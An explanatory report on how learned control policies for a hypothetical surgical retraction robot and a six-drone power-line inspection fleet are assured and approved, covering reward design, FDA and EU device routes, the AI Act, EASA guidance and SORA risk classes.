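# Safety assurance for learned control policies in surgical robots and autonomous drones

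## What a learned control policy is and why it is hard to approve

A control policy is the part of a robot that turns sensor readings into the next movement. Engineers have traditionally written it by hand, as equations and rules. A learned control policy is instead a function, usually a neural network, produced by training. A computer adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the movements score well in trials or resemble those of an expert. A network may have thousands of weights or many millions.

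Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Surgical robots and drones both need it before they go near people. The usual methods were developed for hand-written software, and they fit learned policies badly, partly because nobody can read a safety rule from a list of weights. There is also a legal problem, because much of what aviation regulators have published on machine learning is still draft or advice.

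### Two running examples

Two hypothetical machines serve as examples throughout.

In example A, a surgeon dissects while a learned policy moves a second instrument to hold tissue out of the way, which surgeons call retraction. The instrument's tip moves at up to 20 mm/s and must not touch a nearby blood vessel.

In example B, six quadcopters of 4 kg each inspect a power line in a sparsely populated area. One remote pilot is responsible for all six, which fly at up to 10 m/s and beyond the pilot's sight.

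Both machines move fast, which leaves little time for correction. If a person takes a quarter of a second to react, the instrument travels 5 mm and the drone 2.5 m in that time. A 4 kg drone at full speed carries 200 joules of kinetic energy.

The risks differ, though. In surgery, anatomy varies between patients, tissue changes shape under the instrument, and the patient is the one at risk, with a surgical team watching. The drones endanger people on the ground who have no part in the inspection. They also accumulate exposure quickly, because six aircraft flying for an hour add six flight hours. Over a long enough programme, even a rare failure will occur.

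### From state to action, many times a second

Control runs in short time steps. At each step the policy receives the state, a list of numbers describing the machine and its surroundings, and returns an action, a list of numbers that controls the motors. The machine moves, the surroundings respond, and the sensors provide the next state.

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, describe a compact surgical version, which they tested in simulation and on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robotics research platform. The state, *s*, consists of six numbers, three for the position of the instrument's tip and three for its orientation. The action, *a*, also consists of six numbers, which set the tip's speed along each axis and its rotation speed around each axis. The policy is the function π that gives the action for each state, written *a* = π(*s*). The state does not include the vessels,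 and Hu and colleagues mark such structures separately as no-go zones.

A retraction policy like the one in example A would also need information about how the tissue stretches, perhaps from a camera image or a force reading. In example B, the state would include positions and speeds, wind, battery charge, the distance to the power line and the locations of the other five aircraft. The action could be a velocity for each drone.

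Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error, often in a simulator first. After each step the training program computes a reward, a number that rates what just happened. It then changes the weights so that actions leading to high totals become more likely. Formally, it searches for the policy that maximises the expected sum

E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ],

where each *r* is the reward at one step and E averages over chance variation in tissue, wind or starting position. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, put it more simply in a 2021 concept paper: the network receives reinforcement for positive results and punishment for negative ones.

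Imitation learning does not need a reward. Experts perform the task while a recorder stores each state with the action the expert took. Training then adjusts the policy's weights until its actions are close to the recorded ones.

Developers also combine the methods. In many surgical tasks the policy earns a reward only when it succeeds, and random trials seldom succeed. DEX, an algorithm that Hu and colleagues use, therefore adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the policy's action and an estimate of the expert's action. The estimate is a weighted average of all the recorded expert actions, and each action's weight decreases exponentially with the distance between the state in which it was recorded and the current state.

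### Frozen and continually learning policies

After training, developers can fix a policy's weights permanently (a frozen policy) or let them keep changing in use (a continually learning policy). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats this distinction as basic and, in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, calls the two types "learned AI" and "learning AI".

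A developer can assure a frozen policy during design, before anyone relies on it. The developer may use data from service to train a better version, but must then assure that version too. With continual learning, nobody can qualify each version, so the assurance has to cover the learning process. The FAA regards this as a research topic and thinks it may require new regulations, for instance on recurrent certification. The policies in examples A and B are both frozen.

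A learned policy's performance can change even when its weights are fixed. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes data drift, in which operating conditions move away from the data used to develop the model. For example, trees may grow towards a power line, or a hospital may buy a camera that renders colours differently. A component can then fail even though its developer made no mistake.

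### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

DO-178C, aviation's software standard, is an example of ordinary assurance. Luettig and colleagues describe its three layers of requirements. System requirements state the overall intent, high-level requirements add architecture and safety, and low-level requirements guide the code. For example, a rule that a drone keep clear of the power line becomes a requirement for a distance check, then the specification of one comparison, then a few lines of code. Engineers can trace these links in both directions. They derive tests from the requirements, then measure which statements and decisions in the code the tests exercise. This measurement reveals code that no requirement covers.

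A developer can still write the upper requirements for a learned policy, but the chain of traceability breaks below them. The network's weights do simple arithmetic and, in FAA's assessment, "cannot be traced to higher level requirements". The data set takes over the role of the low-level requirements, which *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. The coverage check has no good replacement either. Luettig and colleagues report that counting which neurons a test activates, by analogy with lines of code, does not cover the behaviour in the same way. Failure analysis is also harder because engineers may be unable to list a network's abnormal behaviours in advance.

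The seriousness of this problem depends on the possible consequences of failure. Aviation grades components by design assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no safety effect. The FAA suggests that level D may suit systems on small uncrewed aircraft even where a failure could lead to loss of control, and at level D the standard may require assurance of only the high-level requirements. If so, the missing bottom layer is a smaller obstacle for example B than for an airliner.

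Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because it trains the policy to maximise a reward that stands in for the requirement. Suppose training for example A gives one point for each second of well-held tissue and deducts 50 points for touching the vessel. Over a 100-second retraction, a policy that holds well throughout but touches the vessel once scores 50. A cautious policy that never touches the vessel but holds well for only 40 seconds scores 40, so training will favour the policy that touches it. Raising the penalty to 1,000 only partly solves the problem, because a policy that holds perfectly but touches the vessel in one operation out of a hundred still averages 90. "Must not touch" is an absolute limit, but a sum of rewards lets points for holding tissue offset the penalty for touching the vessel. A developer can keep raising the penalty, but then a policy that hardly moves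 starts to score well by comparison.

Unlike an image classifier, whose answer has no effect on the next image, a control policy also determines which states it encounters next through its actions. A controller that pulls slightly too far stretches the tissue, perhaps into a state that no expert recording contains, so its next action is likely to be worse. Hu and colleagues warn that training data cannot cover every variation and that black-box policies can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. As part of their remedy, they constrain the instrument to stay close to states in the demonstrations.

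This feedback changes what a test score means. Luettig and colleagues use the example of a model that must recognise an object with 98% probability, and ask whether the other 2% compromises safety. In a controller that runs twenty times a second, a poor action in 2% of steps would mean one every two and a half seconds. Most would probably do no harm, since the next step can correct them. The dangerous ones lead to states the policy cannot recover from, and an average over recorded states will not reveal them. Retraining also changes which states occur, so recordings made with an old version may not reliably test a new one.

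"I don't think we need to reinvent assurance," says one industry interviewee in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, who would verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however it is implemented. The FAA's position partly supports this view. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for frozen systems because they require results, namely that equipment does the job it is meant to do and that the effects of its failures are kept acceptably small. But it finds the existing software and hardware guidance, which is the accepted way of showing those results, inadequate. Without traceability, assurance must rely mostly on testing, and Luettig and colleagues call it an open question how to measure when a learned system has been tested enough.

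### Levels of autonomy

The amount of evidence a policy needs also depends on how much of the work a person still does. Surgical robotics measures this on a six-grade scale, which *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* credits to Yang and colleagues.

| Level | Name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon does everything | Conventional open surgery |
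| 1 | Robot assistance | The robot moves under the surgeon's continuous control | da Vinci |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The robot carries out one specific task under supervision | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| 3 | Conditional or supervised autonomy | The robot proposes a plan for the patient and executes it after the surgeon's approval | TSolution One, which mills bone |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot performs whole procedures with minimal intervention | None cleared in the US by 2023 |
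| 5 | Full autonomy | No surgeon takes part | None |

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate the autonomy of the 49 surgical robots they found in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2015 to 2023. They put 42 at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. Only two of the 49 had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and these features helped with patient registration, camera control and measurement, not with manipulating tissue.

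Authors do not apply the scale consistently. Lee and colleagues place bone milling at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, places it at level 4. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* puts surgeon-driven robots such as da Vinci at level 0, one level below their usual rating. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* says the level 3 robots suture or manipulate tissue autonomously, but Lee and colleagues counted three robots at that level, which mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

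According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical equipment, classifies a system by who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result, instead of giving it a single grade. In example A, the surgeon monitors and the policy does the rest. On the six-grade scale, this is level 2 because the robot performs one task under supervision. The grade indicates little about danger because, as Lee and colleagues stress, risk depends on the procedure. A level 2 policy working beside a blood vessel can do more harm than a level 3 hair-harvesting robot.

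For drones, the nearest European equivalent is a scale for AI across aviation. EASA (2026) describes its four levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. At level 0 the AI processes information with no link to decisions. At level 1 it assists a person. At level 2 it takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an unsigned blog summary of EASA's latest draft, distinguishes level 2, where the person can override at any moment, from level 3A, where a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert.

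Example B is on that border. One pilot could in principle override any of the six drones, but may not be able to watch all six closely enough to do so in time. If the pilot can't, the operation looks more like 3A.

### Law, guidance, standards and research proposals

The documents that govern such machines differ in force, and people in the field often call all of them "requirements".

Binding law in European aviation includes Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, known as the Basic Regulation, and, since 2024, the EU's AI Act. In the United States, it includes the aviation rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. Medical devices have their own laws and approval routes in both Europe and the United States.

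A regulator's guidance explains how an applicant can satisfy the law. EASA, for example, supplements its binding rules with non-binding "acceptable means of compliance" and guidance material. Draft guidance carries even less weight, but it shows what the regulator is likely to ask.

Committees of experts, including manufacturers, tool vendors and academics, write consensus standards such as DO-178C. The usual way to get approval is to follow an accepted standard. Luettig and colleagues note that applicants may propose another way, but the authority may not agree to it. They also see a circular problem, because standards record established practice, and nobody can establish practice in flight without certification.

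A research proposal, such as the method of Hu and colleagues, is not binding. A developer can use it and offer the results as evidence, but the regulator does not have to find them convincing.

These categories can overlap within a single project. EASA wrote in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that the text was not "definitive or detailed guidance". But the paper also allows EASA to cite its contents in a certification review item, a document specific to one applicant's project, so a particular company can be required to respond to advice written for the whole industry.

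EASA has not yet finished even its advice on reinforcement learning in aviation. The detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that it proposed in November 2025 cover only supervised and unsupervised learning at levels 1 and 2, with reinforcement learning to follow later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A new issue of the concept paper covers reinforcement learning and level 3, but EASA (2026) released it in June as a proposal, with comments due by 12 August, and the agency still described it as proposed in September. If the policy in example B was trained by reinforcement learning, its developer must comply fully with general aviation law but has only a draft to indicate how EASA might want that training assured.

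## Choosing the approval route for a surgical robot

In the United States a surgical robot is a medical device, and its manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell it. Under the well-established procedure, the manufacturer states what the robot is for, determines its risk class and makes the submission that class requires. But the FDA has no guidance specifically for surgical robots that choose their own movements, so the class of such a robot, and therefore its approval route, can be uncertain.

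### Intended use

The intended use is the manufacturer's statement of what the device does, which patients it is for and who may use it. In example A, it might read "to hold soft tissue aside during keyhole abdominal surgery in adults, under the supervision of the operating surgeon". Each phrase affects the testing. The manufacturer doesn't need a study in children because the statement covers only adults. It does have to test the device on several organs that stretch and tear differently, because "abdominal surgery" includes them all. If the manufacturer also advertises that the software finds blood vessels, it has to prove that too.

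The FDA authorises a robot for particular procedures, and a manufacturer cannot assume that authorisation for one covers another. Surgeons had used robots in other operations for two decades by 2021, but the FDA still allowed studies of robotic mastectomy only under an approved investigational exemption, according to *FDA updates safety communication* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a da Vinci model for one form of mastectomy.

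### Device class and type of submission

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes how the FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. General controls, such as adverse-event reporting and a quality management system, apply to all three classes. Special controls are extra requirements for a particular type of device.

| Class | Risk | Usual submission | What the manufacturer has to show |
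|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Usually none | That it follows the general controls |
| II | Moderate | 510(k) | That the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale |
| II, new type | Low or moderate | De Novo | That general and special controls are enough to keep the device safe and effective |
| III | High | Premarket approval (PMA) | That the device itself is safe and effective, with clinical evidence |

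Most AI-enabled devices so far have been class II and have come through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer compares its device with a predicate, a similar device already on sale. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and test data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Intuitive, the maker of da Vinci, uses this route for its instruments. In March 2026 the FDA cleared a set with force feedback as class II devices under the regulation "Endoscope and accessories" (FDA letter in Innolitics, *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments*, 2026).

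A device with no predicate starts in class III by law, even if it is fairly harmless. Its manufacturer can file a De Novo request for the FDA to put it in a lower class. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new type of device with its own special controls, and other manufacturers can later use the device as a predicate. Virtual Incision took this route in February 2024 with a miniature robot for bowel surgery. The special controls for that type of robot include clinical testing, further testing after the robot goes on sale and a training programme, according to Innolitics (2024). The robot already retracts tissue, but a physician controls it.

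The FDA aims to review a 510(k) within 90 days, a De Novo request within 150 and a PMA without an advisory panel within 180. The count excludes time the manufacturer spends answering questions.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Software in those fields usually interprets an image or signal and leaves the action to a doctor, so its record is a weak guide to a control policy that moves a surgical instrument.

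### How autonomy can change the class

Heather Agler, deputy director of the FDA office that reviews surgical devices, told a military health conference in August that adding autonomy can change a device's classification: "what was a Class II device may require PMA" (*Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, 2026). Her slides give no threshold for this change, but they list six risks that autonomy can introduce. The right-hand column below applies them to example A.

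| Risk | What it could mean in example A |
|---|---|
| An error takes effect before anyone can correct it | The tip reaches the vessel before the surgeon can react |
| Harm to the patient | The instrument tears the vessel |
| Failure to adapt | An artery takes an unusual course, or scarred tissue does not stretch |
| Automation bias | The surgeon sees an odd pull but assumes the policy is right |
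| Loss of situational awareness | The surgeon concentrates on dissecting and loses track of the other instrument |
| Rejection of the automation | The surgeon distrusts the policy and keeps overriding it |

Agler lists possible mitigations but does not match them to the risks. They are bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, validation of the algorithm, and human factors testing, in which typical users work with the device while observers look for mistakes. Bench tests can measure how far the tip travels after a stop command, but testing whether a surgeon busy dissecting will give that command in time requires human factors testing. The FDA held a town hall in July 2026 to explain its final guidance on that subject, according to its *CDRH New* (2026).

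Reducing some of these risks can increase others. For example, a display that helps sceptical surgeons trust the policy may lead others to stop checking it.

### What the FDA has cleared so far

Past decisions give some idea of the threshold. Lee and colleagues found that most of the 49 surgical robots in their review had come through 510(k) and a growing number through De Novo. The FDA has therefore not treated autonomy as an automatic reason for a PMA. It put AquaBeam, the level 2 waterjet, in class II through a De Novo decision in 2017. But a surgeon using AquaBeam marks out the prostate tissue on an ultrasound image before the jet starts. A retraction policy selects its movements during the operation, so the surgeon has no complete plan to approve beforehand.

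Lee and colleagues also found robots whose marketing material described machine-learning features that their FDA records did not mention. A developer looking for a precedent cannot rely on a competitor's marketing, because the FDA may never have assessed the advertised feature as machine learning.

The review's search dates from December 2023. By the end of 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, but that total isn't directly comparable because Lee and colleagues counted only surgical robots. Newer products do include machine learning. Agler gives the example of Moon Surgical's Maestro, which recognises surgical instruments in the video and moves the camera to keep a chosen one in the centre. Another product, from Covidien, marks on the screen where an instrument left the view. A badly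 aimed camera can leave the surgeon without a view at a bad moment, which is a less direct risk to the patient than injury from a badly aimed retractor.

Nearly all experience with surgical robots is with ones that surgeons steer. Intuitive reported over 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*. The FDA's descriptions reflect this. The agency wrote in a 2015 discussion paper, which FDAnews (2015) republished, that no surgical robot on the market performed minimally invasive tasks autonomously. Its public page, FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, says the device is "not actually a robot" because it needs direct human control. One FDA product classification, for a system with several robotic arms, specifies instruments "controlled by a qualified surgeon".

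A policy that steers an arm by itself does not easily fit that wording. A 2025 white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES argues more broadly that the FDA's classes suit devices with fixed functions but not hybrids of hardware and AI.

### The draft guidance of September 2026

On 24 September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should include in submissions for robotically assisted surgical devices. It appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on these devices, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), by the insurer Medmarc. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page document with criteria for system stability and latency, instrument motion and position control, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training.

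The FDA wrote these criteria for teleoperated systems, in which a surgeon's hand movements become instrument movements. Several of them take on a different meaning when a policy gives the commands:

- **Latency** is the delay between a command and the movement. In example A, 50 milliseconds of delay at full speed is 1 mm of travel. A useful measurement would start when the camera captures the scene, because the policy needs time to process the image before it commands anything.
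- **Stability** means that the arm settles instead of oscillating. The policy reacts to tissue that its own pull has just moved, so an arm that is stable on the bench could still oscillate when it is holding tissue.
- **Position control** concerns the gap between where the controller sends the tip and where the tip goes. An arm can pass this test perfectly while the policy sends it to the wrong place.
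- **Clinical data** on a teleoperated robot reflect the skill of the surgeons as well as the machine. For example A, the trial would also have to show how often surgeons intervened, since good results might depend on their rescues.

According to Medmarc, the draft covers systems "under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner". It excludes autonomous systems, remote teleoperation (where the surgeon's console is outside the operating room) and certain robotic catheters. The FDA says some of the recommendations may be relevant to autonomous and remote systems.

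Example A falls between these descriptions. The draft may apply because a surgeon supervises the retracting instrument, but it may not because nobody steers the instrument. A cautious developer would follow the draft's sections on robot arms, software and cybersecurity anyway, and ask the FDA what else to submit for the control policy.

Some commenters on the draft want the FDA to require less. In a letter of 23 November, the Advanced Medical Technology Association, an industry group, called for more risk-based and less prescriptive guidance, Targeted News Service reported. Industry and patient groups also asked the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*.

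According to the Congressional Research Service, since 2022 the law has required manufacturers to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale if their device contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA can shorten its cybersecurity recommendations but cannot waive this requirement. It has more freedom over testing. Less prescriptive guidance would let the developer in example A argue for its own mix of simulation, animal and clinical evidence, but a small company would be less sure what a reviewer will accept.

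The FDA has made the final version a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The agency gives the same priority to finalizing its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers marketing submissions and managing a device over its lifetime. This second draft matters to example A because it is about the AI, not the arm. Neither document will be binding even when final.

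A policy built on a generative model, the kind of AI that produces text or images, may face additional questions. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to assess the risk of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

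### The December workshop

The FDA held a public workshop on the excluded systems on 2 and 3 December 2026. It invited manufacturers, regulatory specialists, healthcare providers, patients and the public to discuss robotic devices with autonomous or remote capabilities, to improve how it weighs their benefits and risks, according to FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026). Medmarc reported that the programme covered terminology, technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and future policy, including policy for devices still in development.

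Speakers at the meeting discussed the technology's safety and promise, and said advances in several fields had accelerated autonomous capabilities, according to RAPS. Public funding is also speeding development. The US health research agency ARPA-H is providing up to $175.3 million over five years for work that includes autonomous robots to treat stroke, according to Medmarc.

The workshop created no new requirements. Its agenda included terminology, which suggests that the FDA has not settled what "autonomous" means for these devices, even though the scope of its draft depends on the word.

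Under an executive order of September 2026, federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". FDA pages may contain either name, so anyone searching for the eventual policy may need to try both.

### Early advice and permission for trials

A developer can put such questions to the FDA before submitting a marketing application, and Agler advises that it is never too early to do so. The most useful type of formal request, or Q-Submission, is the Pre-Submission, in which the developer describes the device and asks specific questions. According to Agler, the FDA sends written feedback within 70 days, or five days before the meeting if that is sooner, and usually holds the meeting 70 to 75 days after receiving the request. The feedback does not commit the agency to a favourable decision, but it can prevent an expensive redesign.

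Developers can use the same channel to ask about the FDA's objections to a marketing submission. The FDA aims to respond within 21 days if the developer asks within 60 days of the agency's letter, and within 70 days if the developer asks later.

To try an unapproved device on patients, the developer needs an investigational device exemption. For a study with significant risk, the FDA must approve the exemption and an ethics board must approve the study. The FDA has 30 days to respond to the application. A developer who is unsure whether the risk is significant can request a formal determination, which takes 90 days. An instrument that pulls on tissue beside a blood vessel almost certainly poses significant risk, so the developer of example A would do better to assume it does and use the Pre-Submission to discuss the trial itself, such as what to compare the policy with and when to stop the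 trial.

### The European route

The European Union regulates surgical robots under Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which sorts devices into four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). A manufacturer determines a device's class by applying a list of rules to its intended purpose, without looking for a predicate device. Software that drives a device takes the device's class.

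For every class above I, a notified body has to assess the manufacturer. A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated. It audits the quality system, examines the technical and clinical evidence and issues the certificate that the manufacturer needs before applying the CE mark. It may discuss the application with the manufacturer but may not act as its consultant, so a developer cannot expect the kind of advice the FDA gives in a Pre-Submission. If the manufacturer and the notified body disagree about the class, the national authority decides.

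Surgical robots that cut or seal tissue with electrical energy usually fall in class IIb, but Rule 22 of the MDR could raise example A to class III. The rule covers active therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device", and it lists closed-loop systems as an example. The retraction policy works in a closed loop, since it senses the tissue and then moves it, but it is debatable whether this sensing counts as diagnosis. The developer could argue that the policy only locates tissue. That argument would be harder to make if the policy also identifies vessels or judges whether tissue has enough blood supply.

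The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. Example A meets both conditions, so its provider must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, inform users, provide for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The notified body checks these points as part of the MDR assessment.

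These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices.

In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed a more fundamental change, a revision of the MDR that would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's annex. Most of the high-risk duties would then no longer apply to them directly. A developer should plan for August 2028 and check the proposal's progress before finalizing its documentation.

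### The technical standards

The most specific standard for surgical robots is IEC 80601-2-77, which adds to IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment. The manufacturer must identify the robot's essential performance, meaning any function whose loss or degradation would create an unacceptable risk, and show that the robot stays safe when a single component fails. In example A, holding tissue without letting go or pulling harder would probably count as essential performance. It is less clear how these requirements apply when a policy working as trained takes a wrong action, because no component has failed.

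IEC 62304 covers the software's life cycle, including planning, requirements, design, testing, maintenance, version control and the handling of faults. Its 2015 amendment keeps three safety classes, and class C is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. Example A would start in class C, although a safeguard outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on force, can justify a lower class. Class C calls for a detailed design of each software unit. The developer can write one for the program that runs the network, but not a meaningful one for the weights.

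IEC TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It helps a manufacturer describe how the surgeon and the machine divide the work, and consider how that division affects risk and usability. This description would be a good opening for a Pre-Submission. Manufacturers use all these documents alongside ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices.

### The route for example A

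The choice between 510(k), De Novo and PMA depends first on whether a suitable predicate exists. The developer in example A could name a cleared robot on which the surgeon moves the retracting arm. The intended use would match fairly well, but reviewers of that robot had to check whether the tip goes where the surgeon sends it. In example A, reviewers must also check whether the policy sends the tip somewhere safe, which looks like a different question of safety. Maestro is closer in technology because its software already moves an arm, but it holds a camera, which is a different use from pulling on tissue. The FDA does not let a manufacturer combine the intended use of one predicate with the technology of another.

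De Novo therefore looks like the most plausible route if special controls can keep the risk moderate. These might include a limit on force, a tested stop function and a clinical study. If the FDA doubts that such controls are enough, the developer will need a PMA.

| Question | Answer for example A | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a medical device? | Yes, in both the US and the EU | Settled |
| Can a US trial in patients begin without FDA approval? | No, because the risk is significant | Settled for practical purposes |
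| Which US submission does it need? | Probably De Novo, possibly PMA | Needs the FDA's advice |
| Does the 2026 draft guidance apply? | In part | Needs the FDA's advice |
| How much clinical evidence is enough? | No published figure exists for autonomous retraction | Needs the FDA's advice |
| Which MDR class is it in? | Probably IIb, or III if Rule 22 applies | The notified body reviews it, and the national authority settles disputes |
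| Is it high-risk under the AI Act? | Yes, with duties from August 2028 | Settled under the present text, but the MDR revision could change it |

The developer can also change the product to make the route easier. If the policy only proposed a position and the surgeon confirmed each movement, the case for a 510(k) would be stronger, but the surgeon would have to keep interrupting the dissection. Alternatively, the developer could first market the arm under the surgeon's control and add the policy later. The arm would then have a clinical record, and the second submission could focus on the policy. A predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make agreed software changes without a new submission, probably would not cover that step, because handing control from the surgeon to the policy changes the safety questions.

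## Choosing the approval route for a drone operation

Regulators must approve a surgical robot as a product, but with small drones they mostly approve the operation, meaning a certain kind of flight, in a certain kind of place, by a named operator. They look closely at the drone's design only if the flight is risky enough. An operator may therefore be able to legally fly a drone that uses a learned control policy before any regulator has decided how to approve the policy itself.

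### The three European categories

Regulation (EU) 2019/947, which is binding, sorts drone flights by risk.

| Category | Typical flight | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A drone under 25 kg, within the pilot's sight and no higher than 120 m | None in advance |
| Specific | A flight that exceeds one of those limits | Authorisation from the national aviation authority, after a risk assessment |
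| Certified | Carrying people, or dangerous goods that could harm bystanders | Certification of the aircraft and operator, much as in crewed aviation |

Example B belongs in the specific category because the drones fly beyond the pilot's sight. For some common types of flight, the regulation contains a standard scenario with fixed conditions, and for others EASA has already published a risk assessment. The operator should first check whether either covers its operation. Six drones with one pilot and a learned policy probably fit neither, so the operator has to do its own assessment.

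The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA adopted the current version, SORA 2.5, in September 2025, and its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the full method. SORA is a recognised way to satisfy the law, but an operator may propose another. The older SORA 2.0 material also remains in force under EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), but national authorities can phase it out. Civil Aviation Authority Norway, for instance, accepted new applications under SORA 2.0 only until 31 March 2026 (*Overgang til SORA 2.5*, 2025).

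SORA aims to make drones no more dangerous to uninvolved people than crewed aircraft. The target on the ground is fewer than one death per million flight hours. The target in the air is fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per ten million flight hours, or per billion flight hours where air traffic control separates aircraft.

The method has ten steps. The operator describes the operation in step 1, and the other nine steps turn that description into a list of things to prove.

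### Ground risk

In step 2 the operator finds the intrinsic ground risk class, a number that depends on the drone's size, its top speed and how many people live below. These are the values for the two smallest sizes of drone:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled area, no uninvolved people | 1 | 1 |
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 |
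| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 |
| More than 50,000 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose each drone in example B is 0.9 m across. The inspection needs only 10 m/s, but SORA uses the highest speed that can be commanded, because a drone that is out of control may exceed the operator's limit. If the designer's maximum is 20 m/s, the left-hand column still applies.

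Under SORA, land with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre is "sparsely populated", which gives example B a class of 4. Much of the land under a power line is emptier than that, but the most densely populated part of the area determines the class. The area includes the planned flight path, a margin for recovering from abnormal situations and a buffer where a falling drone might land. Under the simplest rule, the buffer is as wide as the drone's height above the ground, so one hamlet near the line can determine the class for the whole flight.

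In step 3 the operator can reduce the class with mitigations. In example B the operator can probably subtract one point for sheltering, because a 4 kg drone is unlikely to break through a roof and most people under it will be indoors. The authority might disagree if farm workers are often in the fields. The operator could also claim a point for watching the ground and steering away from people, but one pilot can hardly do that for six drones. A parachute can reduce the class by one or two points, though it may not open in time at the low heights flown during an inspection.

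With sheltering alone, the final ground risk class is 3.

### Air risk

In steps 4 and 5, the operator rates the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft, from ARC-a (negligible) to ARC-d (high). Uncontrolled airspace below 500 feet, over countryside and away from airports, is ARC-b.

The operator might argue for ARC-a because EASA lists flight at very low altitude, close to obstacles, as a possible case where crewed aircraft generally do not operate. But helicopters also inspect power lines, so the operator would have to show that none will be flying there.

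Step 6 sets requirements for avoiding any aircraft that appears. It sets none for flights in ARC-a. In ARC-b, the drones need a basic means of detecting the other aircraft, deciding what to do and moving out of the way. Below 500 feet, EASA expects the manoeuvre to be mostly a rapid descent. In example B, a drone would have to descend past live wires, possibly while five others do the same. The operator has to show that the policy, or whatever overrides it, can do this safely.

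### The SAIL and its loss-of-control rate

Step 7 combines the two risks into the SAIL, the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level. Each risk class requires a minimum SAIL, and the higher of the two minimums applies.

| Minimum SAIL | Final ground risk class | Air risk class |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 or less | ARC-a |
| II | 3 | ARC-b |
| III | 4 | None |
| IV | 5 | ARC-c |
| V | 6 | None |
| VI | 7 | ARC-d |

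Example B has a ground risk class of 3 and an air risk class of ARC-b, so it is at SAIL II. If the authority rejects the sheltering claim, the ground risk class returns to 4 and the operation moves to SAIL III. Any operation with a ground risk class above 7 belongs in the certified category.

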